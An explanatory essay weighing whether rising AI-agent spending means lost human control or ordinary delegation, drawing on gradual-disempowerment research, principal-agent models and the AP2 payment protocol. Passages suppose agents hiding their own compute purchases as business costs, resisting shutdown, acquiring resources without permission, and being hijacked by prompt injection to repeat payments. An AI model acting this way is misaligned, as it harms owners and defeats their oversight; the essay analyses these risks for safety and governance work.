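# Does growing AI spending power signal lost human control or ordinary delegation?

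## What agent spending is, and the two readings of its growth

AI agents are artificial intelligence systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Since the end of 2025, banks, card networks and shops in several countries have let agents book events, order goods and pay for them with a customer's or a company's money. The sums are small so far, and writers on AI disagree about what it would mean if they became large. Some would read the growth as an early sign that people are losing control of the economy. Others see ordinary delegation, in which an owner lets someone else handle the money and can withdraw that permission at any time.

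### One purchase and the parties to it

The payments news site The Paypers reported in *Visa and Lianlian complete first B2B agentic transaction* that LoopXPay, an agent from the payments company Lianlian DigiTech, bought a product sample for a business. The agent identified what the business needed, recommended suppliers, compared the options, placed the order and paid in one automated workflow. It followed spending controls and approval rules that the business had set.

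The business in this story is the agent's owner, the person or organisation whose money an agent spends and for whom it should act. Lianlian is the provider, the company that supplies, and can alter, the model or platform on which an agent runs. The controls make up the mandate, which is the authority an owner gives an agent to spend, with limits on amount, purpose and time. The business can withdraw the mandate (revocation) so that the agent makes no further payments under it. It can also reject a single order (an override), say because the supplier looks doubtful, and leave the mandate in force.

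The business owned the money until the supplier received it, and the agent made some of the choices about how to spend it. It is uncertain how many, since an agent that "recommends" suppliers may leave the final choice to a person. Agent-directed spending means payments for which an agent chose the recipient, item, amount or timing. It excludes a monthly payment that a person sets up and a computer makes. Agent-managed capital means assets that an agent decides how to invest, whoever legally owns them.

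Several purchases that companies have announced barely meet this definition. *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* (The Paypers) describes a consumer in Denmark who asked an agent to book a coffee tasting. The agent booked and paid only after the consumer had explicitly approved. In a British trial in November 2026, customers used an agent to order nine small pizzas from Papa Johns. According to *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card* (Faisal, 2026), the customers described the occasion and their diets, the agent suggested flavours and quantities, and the customers settled on the order and confirmed it. The agent then requested payment from a Lloyds bank account, within limits agreed with the bank. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) points out that this agent belonged to Papa Johns. An agent's "owner" is usually both the party whose money it spends and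 the party whose interests it serves, but this agent spent the customers' money and served Papa Johns.

Other trials come closer. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard and Ant International had an agent buy a cup of coffee based on an intention the consumer had recorded in advance. In a separate pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within parameters a business had set.

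### The loss-of-control reading

The case for worrying about who chooses, even where nobody loses ownership of anything, comes mainly from one paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the question of why an economy serves people at all. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The buyer has money to offer them mainly because the buyer does useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. (The figures overlap, since one counts what people buy and the other what they earn.) Human work therefore drives most of supply, and human wants drive most of demand.

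Some of this steering is deliberate, as when consumers boycott companies, workers strike, or donors give to causes. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on influence that nobody plans. Everyday purchases show what people want, and firms that depend on workers and customers have to respond. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because people have never seen an economy without it.

AI could weaken households' spending power by replacing human labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Income would then no longer go mainly to workers, and without redistribution on an unprecedented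 scale, households would have less to spend.

AI could also replace human choice, including choices about how to spend money. Companies might let AI systems decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use, while consumers let them pick products. Algorithms for recommendation, trading and logistics already make a small share of such choices. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to raise that share, because firms that keep strict human oversight would fall behind rivals that hand decisions to faster and better systems. They also doubt that people could closely oversee activity of such speed and scale. AI systems would direct a growing share of resources, and production would follow human preferences less and less. This could happen even if no agent seeks power and each follows its instructions correctly.

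They call the result disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to direct resources or influence outcomes, and they distinguish two degrees of it.

In relative disempowerment, people keep their purchasing power and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, while capital income, government transfers or a universal basic income keep households comfortable. As an invented example, if households buy 70% of output and their spending doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, their share falls to 7%. In the paper's end state, almost all economic activity might go into AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure built for purposes that mean nothing to people.

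Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because other customers pay better. Entertainment and some other things could stay cheap while necessities became unaffordable. Markets might also become too fast and complicated for anyone to make informed economic decisions.

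Falling living standards would reveal absolute disempowerment, but relative disempowerment could occur even while growth and income figures look good, so an early warning would have to come from some other statistic. Kulveit and colleagues propose several, including the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and "the scale of unsupervised AI spending". The loss-of-control reading treats rising agent-directed spending as itself an early sign of disempowerment. It is cruder than their proposal because it doesn't separate supervised spending, such as an agent buying a sample under rules its owner checks, from purchases nobody looks at.

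The economic argument is also a forecast. Its two statistics describe an economy that people still drive, and the labour share stayed near 60% through a century of earlier automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break that pattern because of its breadth, but the figures do not show that this has begun.

### The ordinary-delegation reading

On the ordinary-delegation reading, owners remain in charge as agents spend more, because they can revoke the agents' authority. When a company hires a purchasing manager, its directors make fewer purchasing decisions, but nobody concludes that they have lost control of the company's money. Banks have begun to write a similar view of agents into their contracts. According to Neely, Citi now makes customers who give a third-party agent access to their account bear the losses, even after a hack, and Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything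 their agent does until the bank learns that they have revoked access. These terms are harsh on customers, but they treat an agent's payment as the owner's responsibility, and Wells Fargo's terms presuppose that the owner can end the arrangement.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he labels very rough, the researcher Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to the distant future that worries Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but not that they will lose their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages either, he argues, all income comes from capital, which people own. If AI systems do earn wages, their numbers can grow quickly, and competition among them would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned well above that cost, governments could tax the earnings at more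 than half and give the money to people.

In the discussion beneath the notes, one participant objected to the middle step, observing that companies also face competition, yet some still earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to the limit, though he expected them to come close. The same exchange raised the possibility that an AI system could blur the line between its own consumption and spending that helps produce something for its owner. For example, an agent might buy more computing power than its task requires and book it as a business expense. The purchase would go untaxed and appear in the accounts as an ordinary cost. Davidson agreed that this would be a distinctive way for the economy to tip towards what AI systems want, and that it could happen even if they earned no wages.

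Davidson next considers a suggestion by Kulveit and colleagues that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. He cannot see what would push the economy in that direction. Competition rewards firms that delegate well, but it gives them no reason to hand over ownership of their assets. He writes that a person could keep up with the competition by letting AI systems earn as much as possible on that person's behalf, without any oversight, and still collect the proceeds. He allows that people might give AI systems property out of sympathy, but the market would not force them to.

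Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing over decisions means losing control. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues what its owner wants, could handle complicated problems better than the owner and so increase the owner's effective control. He even says that refusing such a handoff could be a grave mistake. Davidson uses "control" to mean getting the results one wants, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also care about who can direct events. An investor who gives a portfolio to a better manager makes fewer decisions but ends up with more money for their own purposes. Whether the investor has gained or lost control depends on which meaning one uses, and on whether the investor would notice if the manager began to serve someone else.

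Davidson tried to build the opposing case himself and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies supply such systems. To stay competitive, owners have to deploy systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends. Ownership remains legally intact but is worth almost nothing. Davidson still thinks this outcome is unlikely, partly because the change would be gradual enough for people to study it and respond as it emerged.

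Work on inequality gives the ownership argument some support. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay in the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, is about capital becoming concentrated among fewer and fewer people. It cites Thomas Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns, which rose with the size of the endowment. Piketty attributes this to larger funds' ability to hire better money managers and reach more investment opportunities. Those universities delegated decisions to specialists and grew richer. But the specialists were people who had to worry about their careers and legal liability, so the example is better evidence for delegation in general than for delegation to AI.

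*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays the related argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly where it was when AI took over labour. Here too, people keep their fortunes because the advisers work faithfully for them, which the argument assumes without giving an independent reason to expect it.

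### Whether ownership keeps its force

The two sides disagree mainly about whether legal owners keep control once they stop making the decisions. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. Delegation always separates them a little. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company, but its managers run it from day to day. On the ordinary-delegation reading, owners can close the gap whenever it matters by overriding a decision or revoking the authority they delegated. On the loss-of-control reading, the gap widens until owners still have the right to decide but no longer have effective control.

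Kulveit made this point in reply to Davidson, using the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from a chain of bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected, and he could spend it. The revenue is still collected in the king's name, but he now has next to no say in it. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed for defying Parliament and James II was deposed. The objection seems right about how the kings lost power, but the example still supports the narrower point that income can arrive in a person's name for generations without that person being able to direct it.

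Kulveit argued that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital income would depend more heavily on the state. Davidson answered that owners already depend on it completely. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf replied that wages limit the damage, because workers who lose their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. That is a good answer for households with little else to fall back on, though it concerns how much harm losing property would do more than how likely the loss is.

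In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would be enough to prevent human disempowerment, even if humanity entered the age of advanced AI with all the capital and the transition were peaceful. Millidge compares humanity's position with that of the feudal aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, English landowners began in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison fits relative disempowerment well, but it fits the claim about ownership less well, because an aristocrat overtaken by a factory owner can still give orders on his own estate. To show that ownership had lost its force, the example would have to be a landowner whose steward no longer obeyed him.

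The law might also change. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic capabilities still "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025". His doubt complicates both readings, because new laws could weaken human owners or spread the gains among people who own nothing. The essay predicts the second outcome if change comes slowly enough.

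The two sides agree on a good deal. Davidson, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making, so both sides would expect agent-directed spending to rise. Both regard competition to deploy misaligned AI as dangerous. Davidson also grants that only a small fraction of people own significant capital, and he thinks it far more likely that a few people end up with the power than that everyone loses it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, even with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

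Kulveit and Davidson disagree about how much alignment would help. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment would remain a threat even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and resolved conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. Davidson replied that, with such systems, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. For an agent with a company's bank account, Kulveit would ask whom it is aligned to. It might serve the shareholders, the managers, the provider, or the company as an institution with its own interests, and legal title alone isn't enough to tell which.

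Agent spending is tiny at present. Neely reports that Uber told investors third-party AI agents accounted for four rides and about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million in total. Vadim Drozd told The Paypers that agent payments could make up 5% of total transaction volume by 2027, mostly through cheap, repeat purchases. Drozd runs the payment infrastructure company FinteqHub and has an interest in the market's growth.

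## Why a rising total cannot decide between the readings

Davidson and Kulveit et al. both expect agent-directed spending to rise, so each side can cite growth as something it predicted. Deciding between the readings requires observations that only one side would expect.

### Likelihood ratios

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation doesn't help in choosing between the hypotheses.

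In an example with invented figures, a company's agents buy its supplies. An auditor sees a 10% chance that the company is losing control of its purchasing and a 90% chance that it is merely delegating, or odds of 1 to 9. Over the next year the agents' spending doubles. The auditor thinks a doubling was 90% likely if the company is losing control and 80% likely if it is delegating, since cheap and capable agents would get more work either way. Dividing 90% by 80% gives 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9, and the probability that the company is losing control rises from 10% to about 11%.

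Now suppose the company instead orders its agents to stop paying, and the payments continue. The auditor thinks this is 60% likely if the company is losing control and 5% likely under ordinary delegation, where a software fault would have to be the cause. The ratio of 12 raises the estimated probability that the company is losing control from 10%, the starting point for every row of the table, to about 57%.

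| Observation | Probability if losing control | Probability if delegating | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending doubles | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| Spending does not double | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Shutdown fails | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |
| Shutdown works | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 4% |

Repeated growth adds little evidence. Even if every doubling were independent evidence, the auditor's estimate would pass 50% only after 19 doublings, when spending would have grown more than 500,000-fold. In practice the doublings would count for less, because whatever caused one probably helped to cause the next.

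The strength of the shutdown evidence depends on the 5% figure. If the company's software were unreliable and 30% of shutdowns failed for innocent reasons, the ratio would drop to 2 and the estimate would reach only 18%. Using failed shutdowns as evidence therefore requires knowing how often they happen for innocent reasons. A failure at one company is also weak evidence about the economy as a whole, and assessing that would require tests at many companies.

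### Who decides in practice

Spending figures distinguish poorly between the two readings because they measure how much money passes through AI agents, not who made the choices. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyzed how one person can hold the right to decide while another actually makes the decision. They were writing about people in firms and other hierarchies. Their "principal" corresponds to an owner here, and their "agent", a human subordinate, to an AI agent.

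The model starts with several possible projects, such as rival suppliers, which look alike until someone investigates. One is best for the owner, but the agent may prefer another. At least one is so bad that nobody would choose a project without information. The owner and the agent each spend resources investigating. The owner has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*.

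If the owner's investigation succeeds, the owner picks the best project and overrules the agent where necessary. If it fails and the agent has a recommendation, the owner approves it, since the owner doesn't know enough to object and rejecting it would mean doing nothing or guessing. Aghion and Tirole say that the agent then has real authority, although the owner keeps formal authority, the right to overrule.

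The owner's expected gain, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the profit from the owner's best project. The term *α*, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, is the fraction of that profit the owner can expect from the project the agent prefers. The agent effectively decides in a fraction (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

AI spending can rise by the same amount whether people keep or lose real authority over purchases. In an invented example, a hotel group and a bakery chain each raise their agents' budget from $1 million to $10 million, and at both the agents find a usable option 90% of the time. The hotel group hires enough reviewers to keep understanding half of its purchases, so its agents decide 45% of them both before and after the increase. The bakery chain keeps the same few reviewers for ten times as many orders, so they now understand only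 5% of purchases and the agents' share of decisions rises to about 86%.

Whether this harms the bakery chain depends on congruence. If *α* is 0.95, the chain's expected gain per purchase falls from 93% of the best achievable to 86%, and the money it saves on reviewers may well make up the difference. Davidson has this kind of high congruence in mind when he recommends handing decisions to aligned AI. If *α* is 0.3, the gain falls from 64% to 31%, even though the company still owns everything its agents buy.

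A sensible owner who knew that congruence was low would check more. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is (1 − *αe*)*B*, which is five times as large at an *α* of 0.3 as at 0.95 in this example. Aghion and Tirole assume that owners know how far their subordinates' interests match their own, but much of the argument about AI concerns owners who check an agent less because they mistakenly think it is trustworthy. A drop in checking could therefore reflect either ordinary delegation or lost control, so it is ambiguous evidence, as total spending is, though probably less so.

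Another part of Aghion and Tirole's model may not apply to AI. Subordinates in the model investigate harder when the boss interferes less, so a firm can gain by leaving its managers too busy to interfere. A software agent has no obvious reason to search less thoroughly after someone rejects its proposal. If it doesn't, owners of AI agents have one less reason to limit their own oversight.

Aghion and Tirole also consider an owner who lets the subordinate act and then reviews the result, when reversing it costs something. The owner lets small mistakes stand and reverses only those that cost more than the reversal. They assume the cost of reversal is between a small stake and a large one. If it exceeded the largest stake, the owner would never overrule anything, despite keeping every legal right to do so.

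### Level and permanence

How much influence people have today is a separate question from whether they could regain more of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a different quantity for each. The first is the level of effective human agency at a given moment, expressed from 0 to 1 as shorthand rather than a calibrated scale. The second is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency once a hazardous process has begun. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the systems and revise the rules.

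For example, an owner on a six-month sabbatical may leave every purchase to agents and take the work back on returning. That owner has almost no influence while away but an excellent chance of regaining it. Another owner might still reject a third of the agents' orders while dismissing the last employees who know how to buy anything without the agents. The second owner has more influence today but a worse chance of regaining it if it is lost.

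*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This definition covers both getting results and directing events, the two meanings that divided Davidson from Kulveit and colleagues. The paper adds that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. A company that no longer picks its suppliers may still set its budget and strategy. Papa Johns may fully control its agent while the agent adds little to the customer's control. A statistic on "human control" would have to specify whose control it measures, and over what.

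Because a loss of control may be permanent, an indicator also has to change before the loss is complete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over military systems might go unnoticed until people have ceded their authority. People could lose control of AI spending in the same way. A failed shutdown in an emergency is strong evidence of lost control, but it may come when the owner no longer has a practical way to withdraw. Rehearsing the shutdown provides similar evidence while a failure is still harmless.

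Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, tries to estimate when public institutions reach the point of no return. In this model, full delegation to AI erodes people's capacity to challenge its decisions by 8% a year, partial delegation erodes it proportionately less, and disuse erodes it by another 9%. Weaker institutions delegate more, which weakens them further. Below some threshold, rebuilding costs more than an institution would rationally pay. Institutions cross that threshold after 15 to 20 years on the central assumptions, after 40 or 50 if erosion is slower, and after 8 to 12 if it is faster. If governments needed three years to respond, a useful warning would have to come by about year 12 in the central case and by year 5 in the fastest.

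These dates are not forecasts, because Sahoo posits the threshold and takes the rates from studies of outsourcing, privatization and skill loss, and from some research on people who rely on AI. The historical check is weak too. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, since the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year, and the budget figures don't test delegation to AI anyway. Sahoo's model also assumes that delegation erodes human capacity, which is much of what is in dispute between the two readings.

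### When a low probability justifies precaution

An owner can have reason to take precautions against loss of control without believing that reading. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds *C* divided by *L*. Suppose that losing control of purchasing would cost the auditor's company 100 units. A yearly shutdown drill that costs 1 unit and prevents the loss is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A strict cap on agent spending that prevents the same loss but costs 30 units in lost business is worthwhile only above 30%, so it would be justified at 57% but not at 11%.

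The two possible mistakes also differ in how long they last. A company that worries needlessly pays for a few drills and can stop next year. But if it relaxes when it shouldn't, it may lose the ability to withdraw. The loss would then continue indefinitely, and *L* should include all of it.

The total does help in estimating how much prevention is worth. When agent spending doubles, the probability of lost control barely changes, but the amount at stake may double. At a 10% probability and a loss of 100 units, full prevention is worth 10 units. At 11% and a loss of 200, it is worth 22. Most of the increase comes from the larger stake.

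The obvious objection is that this arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if someone makes *L* large enough. Excessive caution can also do harm. If Davidson is right that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned system could be a grave mistake, then a cap on spending might do serious and lasting damage. The argument works best for measures that are easy to adopt and easy for an owner to drop later, such as drills and records of what agents bought. It is much weaker as a case for keeping agents away from money altogether.

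### What existing indicators measure

Of the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues propose, the AI share of GDP is the least useful for distinguishing lost control from delegation. It would approach 100% even in Davidson's version of the future, where owners are still in charge. The fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI is a closer measure of real authority, but it would be high at the bakery chain whether its agents served it well or badly. The scale of unsupervised AI spending is the best of the three because it leaves out purchases that a person examined, but it would still rise if owners stopped checking agents that had earned their trust. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence as a priority for further research.

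The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* grew out of the same concern and aims to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. Metrics of AI's influence alone should be grouped with the adoption counts, because AI can gain influence over purchasing while owners can still refuse or reverse what it does. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of both how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people retain. The dashboard would need the second kind to distinguish lost control from ordinary delegation.

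*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about many proposed metrics. If everyone used AI to write all their code, the post argues, they would not necessarily be disempowered. It suggests sending human overseers examples they ought to reject and counting how many they let through. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading its orders. If reviewers also approve 40 out of 50 planted bad orders, the second explanation looks much more likely. A commenter pointed out that such tests catch mainly the failures their designers expect. They can miss a reviewer who spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or a company that reacts too slowly. And since an owner with a good agent can reasonably choose to rubber-stamp its orders, the tests are better at measuring how much influence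 humans have than how permanent that level of influence is.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends tracking how many of the participants who settle a decision by agreeing to it are human, and setting minimum levels for high-stakes fields. This would show when people have dropped out of a decision, but a person who signs whatever the agent proposes would still count as a participant. Planting errors in the agent's proposals would help show whether that person is checking them.

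Sahoo lists several other measures, some much more useful than others. The gap between human and AI decision speed widens whenever AI gets faster, whoever is in control. Fewer challenges to AI recommendations may mean the recommendations have improved. The job tenure of experts and the ability of institutions to coordinate without AI are more promising measures, because they bear on whether people could take the work back. Outcomes that drift towards goals nobody endorsed would be stronger evidence, but by the time they showed up in statistics, it might be late to respond.

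Asking people whether they feel in control is less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic's *disempowerment patterns* examines conversations in which an AI assistant might undermine a person's judgement. Users tended to like these conversations at the time but rate them poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. The rate of such conversations is rising. The research doesn't cover payments, and Anthropic sells an AI assistant. Still, the findings suggest asking owners about an agent's purchase some weeks later, when they know what they got.

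Other proposed indicators are kinds of misbehaviour by the AI system itself. According to Chin and colleagues, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026) name seven, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition. If an agent bought computing power without permission, that would be hard to explain as ordinary delegation, so a confirmed case would be strong evidence of lost control. Finding no such cases would be weaker evidence of ordinary delegation, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every agent followed its instructions.

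## How a spending mandate is granted, limited and withdrawn

Treating AI spending as ordinary delegation assumes that the owner can stop an agent from paying. The owner has to rely on an app, a bank or a shop to cancel the agent's permission to spend, and some payment systems do this better than others.

### One mandate from start to finish

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open technical rules for payments by agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is now turning AP2 into a formal standard. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for an agent that buys gold sneakers while its owner is away.

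The owner tells the agent what to buy, and the agent drafts the terms. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the owner those terms. Once the owner confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check, the trusted surface signs the terms cryptographically. This produces two "open" mandates. The one for the shop permits the purchase of one pair of shoes in women's size 9 from one merchant. The one for the payment companies permits a payment of up to $200 to that merchant for that order. Both expire after an hour. They also name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without that key.

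The agent finds the sneakers for $199. Thirteen seconds after the open mandates were created, it signs a "closed" mandate for exactly that payment, and six seconds later it signs another for the order. The credential provider, the wallet or other service that supplies the owner's card details, checks the payment mandate and releases a token that stands in for the card number. The merchant checks the order against the owner's terms, and its payment processor checks the payment before taking the money. Both return signed receipts. In a dispute, the records show what the owner approved and what each company saw, but AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves it to others to resolve the dispute.

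The design treats the agent as a possible attacker. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in text the agent reads, such as a product description, hijack it. The merchant and the payment companies therefore have to check the limits in ordinary code. A hijacked agent might still choose badly, but it could not pay $5,000 or send the money to a stranger. Owners can also limit dates and payment cards, set a total budget, or allow repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year. If a company's software doesn't recognize a limit, the company has to refuse the purchase.

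However, a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate like the one for the sneakers unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the earlier attempt, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow this rule. Payment companies may reject duplicates, but they don't have to. If a hijacked agent bought a pair every minute for the full hour, and every company let the orders through, the owner would pay $11,940 under a mandate with a $200 limit. A total budget would prevent this if someone kept track of the amount spent.

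An owner may want to withdraw a mandate before it expires. AP2 recommends that the agent's app let owners manage their active mandates, and that mandates last no longer than the task needs. The checks it specifies for merchants and payment companies cover signatures, matching records and limits, but not whether the owner has withdrawn the mandate. A company could add that check. Without it, the owner depends on the app to stop using the mandate or on the credential provider to refuse a token. Relying on the app is awkward because the rest of AP2 is designed for the possibility that the agent is hostile.

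Removing an agent may have been harder under AP2's first version, 0.1. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, claims that it meant updating a list by hand at every payment processor. This claim needs independent confirmation, because BIAN was promoting its own add-on and the paper gives the wrong release date for AP2.

### Who can stop the next payment

The bank that issued a card normally approves each payment. If the owner asks the bank to block the card, or the token the agent uses in its place, the next request should fail. The card networks have added duties for companies that provide agents. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, Visa requires these providers to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. The alert also recommends, as good practice, that any withdrawal of the mandate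 take effect before the next transaction, but it doesn't list this among Visa's requirements.

In the x402 payment protocol, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent's software signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. No bank has to approve the payment. Anyone who controls the wallet's signing key can pay, so an owner stops the agent by taking the key out of its reach or moving the money elsewhere. Once the transfer is final, the owner cannot dispute it like a card payment and must ask the recipient for a refund. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze a wallet, but the owner cannot count on that.

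| Method | Who can stop the next payment | How quickly | Reversing a completed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The agent's app, or the credential provider by refusing a token | No set time, with expiry as the backstop | Depends on the payment method underneath |
| Agent's card credential | The agent's provider or the card issuer | At the next approval request after the issuer acts | Often possible through a dispute, usually at the merchant's expense |
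| x402 | Whoever controls the wallet | Once the agent can't reach the key or the money | Only if the recipient returns the money |

These methods can overlap. AP2 offers sample code for agents that pay by card or through x402 while the owner is absent. The owner could sign the same $200 mandate for either and have a good chance of recovering the money if the agent paid by card, but almost none if it paid through x402.

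Some owners may prefer a cruder limit, which is to keep the agent's money in a separate account. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes separate accounts that the brokerage Robinhood offers for agents, with set limits and a kill switch. The customer carries the risk. Kiplinger, a personal finance publisher, relays advice to give an agent its own checking account with a small balance. If the account has no overdraft and no automatic top-up, the agent can't spend more than the balance even if every attempt to revoke its access fails.

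### How much an agent can spend before it stops

The amount at risk while an owner waits for a revocation to work is

exposure = payments per minute × average payment × minutes until revocation takes effect

A hypothetical company's agent makes two payments a minute, averaging $40 each, or $80 a minute. If a kill switch takes 30 seconds to work, the agent would spend $40 before it stops. If the company has to email the provider in the evening and the provider acts eight hours later, the agent would spend $38,400.

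The same delay would hardly matter for a slower buyer. An agent that made two $40 payments a day would spend about $27 on average in those eight hours. Human purchasing managers mostly work at about that speed, which is one reason companies have been able to tolerate slow procedures for withdrawing a manager's authority.

The formula counts losses from the moment the owner decides to revoke, but the losses begin with the first unwanted payment. At $80 a minute, if the company took three hours to notice the problem and then used its 30-second switch, it would lose $14,440. A faster switch could save at most $40 of that. Noticing sooner would save much more, and so would a budget. A $1,000 budget would run out after 12 and a half minutes, and the company would lose $1,000 whether revocation took an hour or a week.

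Reversing payments reduces the owner's loss. If the company recovered 90% of the $38,400, it would lose only $3,840, but merchants might have to absorb the other $34,560. The owner's accounts could therefore make revocation look more effective than it was. A better measure would be the time from the owner's instruction to revoke the mandate to the agent's last payment, which a company could find by rehearsing a revocation. AP2's specification sets no maximum for this time.

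### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

If an owner tells an agent to spend no more than $300 on a flight and the agent books one for $500, the owner's position under US law depends heavily on how the agent paid.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E apply to payments from a consumer's bank account. According to the Mondaq alert, the law presumes that a payment is authorized if the consumer supplied the credentials, even when the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The bank therefore doesn't have to cover the loss unless it breached its own security procedures or someone had already notified it that the consumer had revoked the agent's authority. A consumer who switches the agent off in its app but doesn't tell the bank may remain responsible for later payments.

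The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z govern credit cards. A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the owner's conduct gives others good reason to believe that the agent may act. According to the alert, this standard is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that oversteps. But a cardholder can also dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the cardholder and, in practice, the merchant bears the loss. An airline that provided the $500 flight it sold would have a good defense, although some owners who regret a purchase will be tempted to claim that it was not delivered as agreed.

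For a company, the relevant law is usually Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers and which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank then follows it in good faith, even an unauthorized payment generally binds the customer. The company's $300 instruction to its agent is no defence unless it was also part of that procedure.

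It is much less settled whether the owner can recover the extra $200 from the agent's provider. Mondaq describes this as a matter for the common law, argued case by case from what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A signed AP2 mandate with a $300 cap would help the owner a great deal, because the payment companies should have rejected the purchase. A limit mentioned only in conversation would leave more room for dispute. No list of limits covers everything, however. The alert gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could say that no sensible person would have authorized it, and the provider could point out that the user never ruled it out.

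A few companies may offer more than the law requires. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's mistaken purchases. The claim appears among recommendations from the chief executive of Nametag, which has an interest in identity checks, so customers have reason to confirm it before relying on it.

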